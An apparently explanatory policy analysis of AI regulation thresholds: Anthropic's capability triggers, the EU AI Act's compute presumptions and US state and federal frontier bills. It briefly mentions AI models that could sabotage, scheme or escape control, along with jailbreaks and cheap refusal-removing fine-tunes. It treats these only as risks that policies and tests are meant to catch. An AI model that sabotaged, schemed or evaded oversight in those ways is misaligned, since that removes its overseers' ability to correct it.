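| Known chemical or biological weapons (CB-1) | The model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | Maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections |
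| Novel chemical or biological weapons (CB-2) | The model can replace the scarce specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need | Apply protections at least as strong to a wider range of uses, and advise policymakers on the most worrying routes to a weapon |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | People rely heavily on the system and give it extensive access, and it could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | Report on its capabilities, behaviour and monitoring |
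| Automated research | Models can replace Anthropic's entire research staff at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation | Start ambitious security projects, log and analyse all critical development work, and submit Risk Reports to outside review |

The threshold for misaligned AI depends partly on how people use a system, so a model could cross it without becoming any more capable.

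In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, Anthropic places the model above CB-1 and below CB-2. The model therefore needs ASL-3 protections, which include classifiers (separate programs that block dangerous requests and answers), access controls for trusted users, and rewards for outsiders who find ways around the safeguards. It doesn't need the wider coverage that comes with CB-2.

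CB-2 is a much higher threshold than CB-1. For CB-1, the user might be a science graduate with no special training. For CB-2, Anthropic envisions a team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhD graduates of leading universities. To reach CB-2, a model must let this team do work, from designing the agent to spreading it, that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists.

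In May 2026, Anthropic made the CB-2 threshold harder to cross in one respect and easier in another. In version 3.0, a model crossed the corresponding threshold if it could significantly help a moderately resourced team backed by experts. Since version 3.3, it has had to substitute for the scarce expert. A model that makes such a team much faster but can't replace its leading scientist could have met the old condition but would fail the new one. Anthropic also relaxed the condition on harm, from damage far beyond that of COVID-19 to damage comparable to it or worse. It said the new wording better tracks the threat it is concerned about. Findings from before May 2026 therefore used a different threshold from a current finding of "CB-2 not reached".

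If a model passes CB-2, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry defend against well-resourced attackers, probably with security around RAND's SL4, a demanding standard for protecting model weights. Anthropic says it can't commit to the industry-wide recommendations alone, so its own plan only requires protections at least as strong as ASL-3 across more uses.

The threshold for automated research has changed even more often. In version 3.0, a model crossed it by compressing two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Readers could take that to mean doubling researchers' productivity, so in version 3.1 Anthropic specified that it meant doubling the rate of progress in overall capabilities. If effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, two years' progress in one means 81-fold growth, and doubling researchers' output might produce far less.

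In version 3.4, Anthropic clarified that the acceleration condition isn't met when AI only keeps progress at its old pace, even if progress would have slowed sharply without AI and AI is doing a large part of the work. Anthropic wants the condition to capture the start of runaway self-improvement, which it admits has been difficult to define. Measuring it also requires estimating how fast progress would have been without AI, which nobody can observe directly.

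*Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (Techkoll, November 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of the policy shortly before its stock market listing. The Future of Life Institute and its chair, Max Tegmark, criticised the company for racing towards AI that can build itself. The article is an AI-written summary of that report, so it is weak evidence about the details.

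### The company sets, reads and rewrites its own trigger

The obvious criticism of this arrangement is that Anthropic writes the thresholds, runs most of the tests, interprets the results and can change the policy when a threshold becomes inconvenient. A change made in 2024 partly supports this criticism. Anthropic turned its original trigger for autonomous replication into a checkpoint that led only to further tests and preparation, because it had decided that such capabilities didn't need ASL-3 safeguards.

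The timing of another change looks worse. Anthropic put version 2.2 into effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4. The update excluded sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees trying to steal the weights, from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. Anthropic reasoned that its bioweapons scenario involved large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak (a technique that defeats the safeguards across many requests) than from theft. The argument is sensible, but Anthropic narrowed the security requirement shortly before it needed to meet it.

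Anthropic also grades its progress on its safety plans. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October 2026, almost three months early, the company met a goal to find jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic compared its automated system with bounties that ran between April and September. The target is concrete and the comparison is real, but Anthropic chose the target, ran the comparison and declared the result.

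The current policy includes some checks on Anthropic. The company's board must approve changes to the policy in consultation with the trust. The trust can also request an outside review of a Risk Report, and it must approve the reviewers. The policy automatically requires outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and has significant redactions. At least 200 employees see the unredacted reports, and staff can report violations anonymously. Each year, a third party separately reviews whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

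The best evidence in Anthropic's favour is probably the Opus 4 decision, when it applied expensive safeguards based on an ambiguous result. It also publishes its changes and lapses, which lets outsiders criticise them in detail but doesn't stop the company from making the changes. Anthropic thinks that third parties should probably decide which developers have to argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. Lawmakers have adopted parts of the approach. Williams and Freund write that company frameworks have served as a foundation for laws in California and New York, and for the EU's AI Act.

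## The EU AI Act: compute creates a presumption about capabilities

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy required the company to rule out a dangerous capability to keep a model at the lower level. The EU's AI Act puts a similar burden of proof on developers, but only once a model's training compute passes 10²⁵ FLOP. The Act assigns a model to its higher level if the model has "high-impact capabilities", and it presumes that a model above this threshold has them unless the developer shows otherwise.

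The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, describes the Act as regulating general-purpose models according to their capabilities. That is a fair description of the legal test, but in practice compute mostly determines how models are classified, because it is the only measure of high-impact capabilities for which the Act gives a number.

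### The test in Articles 3 and 51

The Act's duties fall on a model's "provider", the company that develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. These duties apply wherever the company is based.

Article 3 defines high-impact capabilities as capabilities that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". It defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to such capabilities and has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread at scale through the products that companies build on the model.

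The European Commission's *Article 51* page has the classification rule. A general-purpose model belongs to the class "with systemic risk" in either of two cases:

- It has high-impact capabilities, as shown by suitable technical tools, including benchmarks. The law presumes this if total training compute is greater than 10²⁵ FLOP.
- The Commission, the EU's executive body, decides that the model has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact.

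The Act does not presume that a model below 10²⁵ FLOP is harmless. A model trained with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP that matched the best in the world would legally be in the class, but its provider might never have to tell anyone. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) limit the duty to notify to models that pass the compute threshold and large enough modifications of models already in the class, so the Commission has to find any other dangerous model itself.

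The legal standard also rises with every new frontier model, because the Commission doesn't read "most advanced" as a fixed level of ability, while the compute threshold stays the same. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), an earlier set of questions and answers, described 10²⁵ as the initial threshold for capturing the most advanced models, which a handful of companies were then developing.

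Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the thresholds, or add benchmarks and indicators, when this is necessary to reflect the state of the art, but the Commission judges when a change is necessary. It would make the change by delegated act, which alters details of a law without a new vote on the whole law. The Parliament or the member states' governments can block the act by objecting within three months.

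### A lower line at 10²³ FLOP

Only a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model can pose a systemic risk in the Act's sense. The Act classifies a model as general-purpose based on whether it can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks. The Commission decided that it couldn't list those tasks, and used compute for this classification too.

| Class | How a model enters it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Not general-purpose | It can do only a narrow set of tasks | None under this part of the Act |
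| General-purpose | It can do a wide range of tasks; the indicator is more than 10²³ FLOP and the ability to generate text, speech, or images or video from text | Technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy, a public summary of the training data |
| General-purpose with systemic risk | It has high-impact capabilities, presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP, or the Commission designates it | All of the above, plus model evaluations, risk assessment and mitigation, reports of serious incidents, and cybersecurity |

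Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence can be exempt from some of the documentation duties, but not if the model poses a systemic risk.

The European Commission derived the 10²³ FLOP figure from a recital that treats models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, as general-purpose. It checked eight models with 0.6 to 3.8 billion parameters and estimated that training them took 7.5 × 10²² to 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. The law firm Bird & Bird notes in *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* that the draft guidelines had set the threshold at 10²² FLOP. By then Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10²³ FLOP, and possibly another 126, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

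Compute is a much weaker trigger here than at 10²⁵ FLOP. A chess program trained with 10²⁴ FLOP is outside the rules because it doesn't generate language, images or video. A speech transcriber trained with 10²⁴ FLOP meets both parts of the indicator, but it isn't general-purpose if transcribing is all it does well. A model below the compute threshold can still be general-purpose if it is unusually versatile. A provider can apply these exceptions to its own model without asking the Commission, whereas at 10²⁵ FLOP it has to notify the Commission and persuade it to grant an exception.

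### Which operations count, and when to count them

Heim and Koessler wanted to leave fine-tuning and synthetic data out of a legal compute count. The European Commission took the opposite approach for the 10²⁵ threshold. Providers should generally include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, and they must include any that directly updates its parameters, such as reinforcement learning. They also count the compute used to generate private synthetic data, even for samples they discard. A provider that generates 100 answers and trains on the best ten counts the compute for all 100. A provider that builds a model from existing weights adds the compute that went into those weights.

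The exclusions are mostly sensible. Providers can leave out the compute used for tests and red-teaming, for failed experiments that contributed only knowledge, for generating synthetic data that anyone can download, and for training reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning.

The exclusion for distillation is harder to defend. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger "parent". The compute used to train the parent doesn't count towards the small model's total, although the compute used to generate private data with it does. A developer could spend 10²⁶ FLOP on a parent and 5 × 10²⁴ on its imitator, and the imitator would fall under the threshold despite having much of the parent's skill. Small capable models are a problem for any compute trigger, but this exclusion makes the problem worse for the EU's. The exclusion does have a practical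 justification, since a company distilling somebody else's model often doesn't know how much compute the parent took.

A provider can estimate the total from the model's design, with the formula of six operations per parameter per token, or from its hardware:

training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak FLOP/s per chip × average utilisation

The estimate has to be accurate to within 30% in the provider's best judgement, so the threshold is somewhat blurred. A model that used 10²⁵ FLOP could have an acceptable estimate of 7.7 × 10²⁴, and one that used slightly less than 10²⁵ could have an estimate of 1.4 × 10²⁵. All operations count equally, whatever their numerical precision, so a developer can't lower the count by switching to lower-precision arithmetic.

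Providers should make the estimate before they begin the main pre-training run, since they have to reserve their processors by then anyway. If the forecast is above 10²⁵ FLOP, the provider has two weeks to notify the Commission. If it is below, the provider has to keep tracking the model's total compute, because the Commission treats any later work the provider does on the model as part of its lifecycle. A model pre-trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP could cross the threshold months later through reinforcement learning.

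It is less clear how much training after release counts toward the compute threshold. The recital covers work done to improve a model "prior to deployment", while under the guidelines providers should monitor compute throughout the model's life. Developers continually update models after launch, so the question will probably end up in court.

### The one-third rule for companies that modify a model

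Many companies fine-tune another company's model. The Act doesn't specify when such a company becomes the provider of a new model, so the European Commission set another compute threshold. A company becomes a provider if its modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

Llama 3.1 405B was trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the threshold for a modification is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If a modification exceeds the threshold and the original model posed a systemic risk, the law presumes that the modified model does too. The company that modified it must then notify the Commission and take on the full set of duties.

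The Commission set the limit relative to the original model's training compute because training a large model on a given amount of new data takes more compute than training a small one. If the company modifying the model neither knows nor can estimate the original compute, the limit is a third of the relevant legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk. This fallback is oddly low for the largest models. A company modifying a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP can use 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP if it knows or can estimate the original compute, but only a tenth of that otherwise.

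Few modifications come close to the one-third threshold, and the Commission concedes that the rule is mainly for the future. A more serious objection is that the modifications that use the least compute can be among the most dangerous. Removing a model's trained refusals, for example, takes far less compute than the threshold. The Commission's underlying principle is whether a modification significantly changes a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The one-third figure is only an indicator of this, which leaves room to treat a small but dangerous modification differently.

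### Designation: Annex XIII

The Commission can put a model in the class whatever its compute. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, a body of 60 independent experts that Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* describes. Annex XIII, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, has seven criteria for the decision:

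- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- training compute, or substitutes such as the estimated cost, time or energy of training
- the kinds of input and output the model handles, including specialised ones such as biological sequences, and the state of the art for each kind
- benchmarks and other evaluations, including how many tasks the model can do without extra training, how well it learns new ones, how autonomous it is and which tools it can use
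- its reach in the EU market, which the law presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access
- the number of registered end-users

The annex gives no weights or passing scores for its criteria. The first three, parameters, data and training compute, overlap heavily because parameters and data together largely determine compute. All three would probably weigh against designating a small, efficient model, so the case for designating it would have to come from its test results. The criteria on users measure popularity, which a mediocre model can also have. They are included because the Act's wording also allows a model to be designated for an equivalent "impact".

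The provider of a designated model takes on the duties as soon as it learns of the decision. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the provider can ask the Commission to reconsider after six months, but it must give objective, detailed reasons that have arisen since the designation. If a model entered the class by passing 10²⁵ FLOP, its provider can present arguments with the notification, but Article 52 provides no later opportunity, even if the model has since fallen behind the frontier.

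### Capability tiers inside the class

The systemic-risk class covers both a model trained with just over 10²⁵ FLOP and one trained with fifty times as much compute, and the Act's text doesn't divide the class further. A Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the EU published in July 2025, divides it by capability. Providers can voluntarily follow the Code to show that they comply with the Act, and its safety and security chapter is for providers of models with systemic risk. Signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI.

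Under the Code, a provider defines risk tiers by what a model can do, and may add other measures, such as how the model tends to behave or how likely harm is. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached, so that the provider plans for it in advance. The Code requires tiers for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The provider explains which safeguards it expects to need at each tier. It then decides, with a safety margin, whether the remaining risk is acceptable before it develops, releases or keeps using the model.

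Whether a provider has to do this work depends largely on compute, but the model's capabilities determine how much protection it needs. Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds already fit the format. Compute also has a minor role within the class, because providers choose when to run lighter tests during development and may base the timing on training compute used.

Some duties apply even to a company whose model reaches none of the dangerous tiers. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses the part of the Code that requires each provider to name who oversees, owns, monitors and independently checks its systemic risks, and to give those people enough staff, money, information and computing power. These duties and the testing are the main burden of a false alarm under the EU's rules. The burden is considerable for a small developer,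 but far less severe than the near-ban that the Future of Life Institute attached to its 10²⁷ threshold.

Providers write their own tiers, a weakness shared with Anthropic's policy. But the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, can demand documents and run its own evaluations. No outsider has that power over a purely voluntary policy. Providers that don't sign the Code must show by other means that they comply. The Commission suggests they compare their measures with the Code's and explain the gaps, and warns them to expect more requests for information.

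### A 2 × 10²⁵ run, from plan to decision

Suppose a company plans a language model in late 2026 with 200 billion parameters and 14 trillion tokens of training data. This training takes about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The company also plans 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP of reinforcement learning. It will use a private model with 100 billion parameters to write 6 trillion tokens of synthetic text and keep only the best of it. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so this adds 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, including the discarded text. The total is 2.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

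Under the hardware formula, ten thousand Nvidia H100s, each rated at 989 trillion FLOP/s and running at 50% utilisation, would take about 47 days to perform 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Even if the true figure is 30% below that estimate, it is 1.4 × 10²⁵, so the company is clearly over the Act's threshold of 10²⁵.

A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the compute threshold, which it will know before training starts. It must report its compute estimate to two significant figures and explain its method. If it fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can still designate the model as having systemic risk and fine the company.

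**Rebuttal.** In its notification, the company says it expects its model to be well behind the best ones. The law allows it to argue that, "exceptionally", the model poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. Its best argument is that the model won't have high-impact capabilities. Since the model doesn't exist yet, the company has to forecast its benchmark scores, for example by extrapolating from smaller models it has trained. The European Commission also strongly advises it to supply details such as the architecture, training methods, data processing and expected use of tools. The company can't argue that its filters and refusal training will make the model safe, because the Commission counts those as ways to manage a systemic risk rather than as evidence that there is none.

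The Commission decides whether the company's arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question. It considers the forecast scores and how far the model exceeds the threshold, here by a factor of two. Before refusing, it sends the company a draft decision, and the company can see its file and respond. Article 52 sets no deadline for the decision, and the company must meet its duties in the meantime.

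If the Commission rejects the arguments, the model has been in the class since it first met the condition. If it accepts them, the duties end when the company receives the decision. The company must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, which could happen if the reinforcement learning works much better than forecast. The Commission can also designate the model later.

It is hard to say who should win. The model would take about as much compute as GPT-4 did in 2023 and one twenty-fifth as much as Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. On the plain meaning of "most advanced", the company has a good case, unless better algorithms have closed much of the gap. But its case rests almost entirely on the model being far from the frontier, and so are many other models just over 10²⁵ FLOP, so the Commission will find it difficult to call the result exceptional if it accepts the argument.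 To reject it, the Commission has to explain how a model well behind the leaders can match "the most advanced".

### Enforcement and the unchanged line in late 2026

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. It can now order a provider to fix or withdraw a model, and can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market before August 2025, such as Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4, have until August 2027 to comply. Hard cases have therefore had little time to arise, and by late 2026 no designation under Annex XIII or successful rebuttal seems to have become public. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, subject to trade secrets.

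The AI Office has begun to treat some providers as having models with systemic risk. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office made its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, and that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties.

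Accounts of these requests, which are not findings that a company broke the law, differ. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August and describes two sets. One went to unnamed companies, including developers of some of the world's most advanced models, and asked about safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), an October news report, instead says the Commission was reviewing replies about safety and security from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese. Mondaq's version is more specific and probably right.

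The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July but left the 10²⁵ threshold in Article 51 unchanged. In April, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that tens of models would pass the threshold in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but the Commission had not committed to doing so.

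The Act's own definition supports the critics. Lawmakers set the compute threshold to identify the most advanced models, but a model trained with as much compute as GPT-4 still exceeds it more than three years after GPT-4. The provider of each such model has to complete evaluations and paperwork, and the AI Office has to spend time on it that could go to the few systems at the frontier. US state laws use a threshold ten times higher.

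There are reasons to hesitate before raising the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, though. A model doesn't become safer because a rival has built a better one, and 10²⁵ FLOP now produces a more capable model than it did in 2023. Providers would also no longer have a duty to notify the Commission of every model between the old threshold and the new one, so the Commission would depend on Annex XIII to find the dangerous ones. Providers that have planned around 10²⁵ FLOP also have some interest in a stable threshold.

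So far, the Commission has mostly answered that the Act is already flexible enough. According to Arab48, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, defended the law's ability to keep pace by pointing to rules that cover a model's whole life and to the advice of the 60-member panel. The guidelines also let providers rebut the presumption if they think it is wrong for their model, but this answer is weaker because the Commission has not shown that it will accept a rebuttal.

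The European Commission is also looking at measures other than compute. Its in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, runs a pool of experts who advise the AI Office on which models to classify as general-purpose and which as posing systemic risk. In its guidelines, the Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities. It promises to keep investigating alternatives that smaller companies could use easily, and says it may take benchmarks into account when deciding whether a model is general-purpose. Article 51 already lets it add benchmarks for the systemic-risk class by delegated act, without a new law.

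## US state laws and federal bills: compute joined to company size

The US threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU's, dates from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The Future of Life Institute published its policy the same day and used the same number for ASL-3. Under the order, a company that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations had to tell the federal government about its training plans, its protection of the weights and its safety test results. It didn't need permission to train or release a model.

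*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) explains the reasoning behind such a threshold: lawmakers can choose the level of performance that worries them and require reports and tests at the corresponding amount of compute. In 2023 no known model had reached 10²⁶ FLOP, so the government was guessing what a model with that much compute could do.

The order set a second threshold, at 10²³ FLOP, for models trained primarily on biological sequences. These models learn from DNA, RNA or proteins instead of ordinary text, and biologists can use them to predict how a mutation changes a virus or to design a new protein. They need far less compute than large language models, so the general threshold would have missed nearly all of them. EvolutionaryScale's ESM3, a protein-design model from 2024, took about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, roughly a hundredth of the general threshold but ten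 times the biological one.

Lowering the threshold a thousandfold for biological sequence data was a crude way to account for capabilities in a compute trigger. It must have covered many harmless protein models, but developers only had to report them. The word "primarily" was a bigger weakness, because a developer could mix the same sequences into a larger body of text and face the higher threshold. California and New York later copied the 10²⁶ figure but left out the biological threshold.

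The order let the commerce secretary replace both figures without an act of Congress. Revoking the order didn't require one either, and President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025.

### SB 1047 adds a price

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill covered a model if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million at cloud rental prices. It also covered modified versions of such a model if the modification took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down, and hire an outside auditor every year. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as a mass-casualty weapon or a cyberattack causing $500 million in damage.

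The price condition was meant to reassure startups and universities, and in 2024 it probably excluded few models that the operation count would have included. Over time, it would have excluded more. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 ($490 million for about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP) implies that a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $98 million. Cloud prices are usually higher than a developer's own costs, so the bill might still have covered such a run, but every fall in the price of computation would have exempted larger runs. Better algorithms would meanwhile have made the exempt models more capable.

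Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it regulated models by their size and cost and ignored what people used them for. He argued that the law could give the public a "false sense of security", because a small, specialised model might be as dangerous as a large one. He also objected that it would hold large models to strict standards even for basic tasks, whether or not anyone used them in high-risk settings or with sensitive data.

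Supporters of the bill replied that the governor was faulting it both for going too far and for not going far enough. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote it, said the veto meant that companies building extremely powerful technology faced no binding restrictions. Throughout the debate, he had argued that startups had nothing to fear because of the bill's size limits.

Newsom was right that compute triggers can miss dangerous smaller models, but that is a reason to cover more models, and he didn't offer a way to do that. His objection that the bill ignored how a model is used fits a model that screens job applicants better than one that might help with a bioweapon. The developer of the second model has to secure the weights and install safeguards before anyone knows who the users will be, so a rule based on use would apply too late.

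### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

A year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, a lighter law that Wiener also wrote. It kept the 10²⁶ threshold but replaced the test of the model's cost with one of the company's revenue. New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with spending tests similar to those in SB 1047. That version also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute, which would have closed part of the gap in the EU's rules. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's law.

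| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Compute line | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| Revenue line | More than $500 million in the previous calendar year, including affiliates | More than $500 million in the previous calendar year, including affiliates |
| Must a developer meet both? | For the full duties, yes. Compute alone brings a short report on each new model, incident reports, whistleblower protections and a ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk | For the main duties, yes |
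| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish summaries of risk assessments, report serious incidents within 15 days | Publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours, register with a new state office |
| Who may change the lines | The legislature. From 2027 the state's technology department recommends changes every year | The legislature |

Illinois has enacted a frontier law of its own, SB 315.

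According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, California and New York already require developers to publish test results, safety frameworks and system cards. Neither state requires a developer to show that a model is safe before releasing it. If a harmless model crosses the compute threshold, its developer therefore loses some staff time and a little secrecy, so the crudeness of the threshold does less harm here than it would have under SB 1047.

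California counts the original training run together with any fine-tuning or reinforcement learning that the developer applies afterwards. A model can therefore cross the compute threshold after its release, as it can in the EU. But California, unlike the EU, doesn't let the developer rebut the classification. A company with enough revenue and a model trained with 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations must meet all of the law's duties, even if the model only generates videos.

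The issue in the last row of the table may soon cause problems. LawAI, a think tank that studies AI law, warned California in 2025 that any threshold would eventually cover too many models, too few, or both, and would need updating. SB 1047 would have let a state agency reset the compute figure from 2027, but LawAI found little else in the final draft that could keep the threshold up to date. It expected lawmakers to leave out updating mechanisms again unless someone advocated for them. Lawmakers included a yearly recommendation in SB 53, but the legislature can ignore it.

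### What the revenue line adds, and what it loses

A revenue threshold spares small firms the full requirements, which would burden them most because writing a safety framework and testing for catastrophic risks costs about the same regardless of company size. As training gets cheaper, more small developers will cross 10²⁶ operations, and the revenue threshold will keep most of them exempt from the full requirements without any change to the compute threshold.

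Revenue is also easy to verify because accountants already measure it, and a company knows last year's figure before it starts a training run. Lawmakers counted affiliates' revenue so that a large company cannot avoid the revenue threshold by moving its models into a subsidiary with no sales.

Adding a revenue threshold can exempt a company that trains a very large model before it earns much. Suppose a startup raises $3 billion from investors, trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, and publishes the weights before it has sold anything. In California it would have to file the short report and the incident reports but wouldn't need a safety framework, even though nobody can recall the weights. Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024, raised billions of dollars before it had a product. The threshold also lags because it uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company whose sales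 take off in February doesn't become "large" until the following January.

A developer must meet both the compute test and the company-size test to face the full duties, so adding the size test can only reduce the number of companies covered. Under the Future of Life Institute's 2023 rule, meeting any one condition was enough, so each added condition brought in more models. The states' approach produces fewer false alarms but more misses. That tradeoff is defensible for a transparency law but would be much harder to defend for a law that required safeguards against theft.

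### Regulating companies instead of models

Some scholars would go further and classify companies instead of models. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, proposes regulating a company once it spends enough on AI research and development, for example a billion dollars a year, whatever the size of its models.

Part of their argument is that a "model" no longer has clear boundaries. Developers update it after release, give it tools, distil it into smaller versions and let it reason for longer. Each change raises the question of whether it is still the same model under the law, while the company stays the same. Many of the risks also come from how a company behaves. It can have weak security, ignore warnings from its staff, or use a powerful system internally for months before the public hears of it. A law that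 starts to apply when a model goes on sale can miss these risks. Bank regulators provide a precedent, since they supervise a large bank as a whole and don't wait for it to launch a risky product.

One objection to company-based laws is that a dangerous model is dangerous whoever owns it. The companies that spend the most will probably be the first to reach a new capability, but as algorithms improve, a firm far below the spending threshold could build an equally capable model a few years later. A company-based law gives society a warning from the first developers and some time to prepare, but it doesn't cover the smaller firms that follow.

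Company size alone is also a poor indicator of whether a firm builds risky AI. A supermarket chain with far more than $500 million in revenue may train only a small model to forecast demand. For this reason, SB 53 needs its compute threshold, and Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer to measure spending on AI. Their approach seems strongest for duties that apply to a whole organisation, such as security and whistleblower protection. Deciding whether to release a particular model still requires some judgement about that model.

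### Two bills in Congress

Congress has not passed a general law on frontier AI, and President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 relies on a secret capability test. The bills before Congress use quite different triggers.

Senators Josh Hawley (Republican) and Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a pure compute trigger of more than 10²⁶ operations, with no revenue test. A developer above that threshold would have to give the Department of Energy its code, training data and weights on request, and could not release the model, even as open source, without complying. The department would test for loss of control, weaponisation by foreign adversaries and what the bill calls "scheming behavior". It would use the results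 to propose a permanent system of oversight, which could go as far as nationalising the technology.

This resembles the first filter that Heim and Koessler proposed, because compute determines which models are tested and the tests measure what they can do. But they wanted only light duties at the first stage. Handing over the weights is not a light duty, and even a small company with a harmless model would have to do it.

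The fine for violations is at least $1 million a day, which Biometric Update expects to deter even the largest companies. That is doubtful at the minimum rate, since a year of fines would come to $365 million, less than the estimated cost of training Grok 4.

The energy secretary could propose a new definition of the covered systems, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution. Such a resolution normally needs both chambers and the president's signature, so changing the compute threshold would be about as hard as passing a new law. The sponsors may have wanted to stop a future secretary from quietly raising the threshold until it covered nobody. A more predictable problem is that the same requirement would stop a secretary from lowering the threshold when algorithms improve.

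Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, developers would face audits and assessments depending on the size of their revenue and resources. A new under secretary of commerce would license independent organisations to carry out the assessments. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk".

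Charlie Bullock of LawAI considers the bill's rulemaking powers very strong. Such powers are important for triggers because they let officials adjust definitions and tests as the technology changes. Hawley and Blumenthal would instead send every change of definition back to Congress.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban "superintelligence" permanently, using a trigger based on capability rather than compute or revenue. Their summary defines superintelligence as a system that can match or exceed human cognitive performance, or one capable of dominating humans. According to WLRN, the definition includes overthrowing the US government as an example. The ban is the heaviest duty attached to any of the triggers, and its definition has the same problem as the Future of Life Institute's ASL-4 wording. Regulators could argue for years about whether a system matches human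 performance, but to enforce a ban they need an answer before someone builds it.

### Anthropic's framework: a lower compute line and two money tests

In its June 2026 *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) proposed a federal law that combines compute with money in a new way:

covered developer = trains models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development

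The spending test covers a startup with $3 billion and no sales once it spends the money fast enough. Anthropic also counts only revenue from AI, which avoids treating a supermarket chain as a large AI developer. The lower compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations settles disputes about models close to 10²⁶. For example, Epoch AI's estimated range for Claude Opus 4 extends to both sides of California's 10²⁶ threshold but is entirely above 10²⁵.

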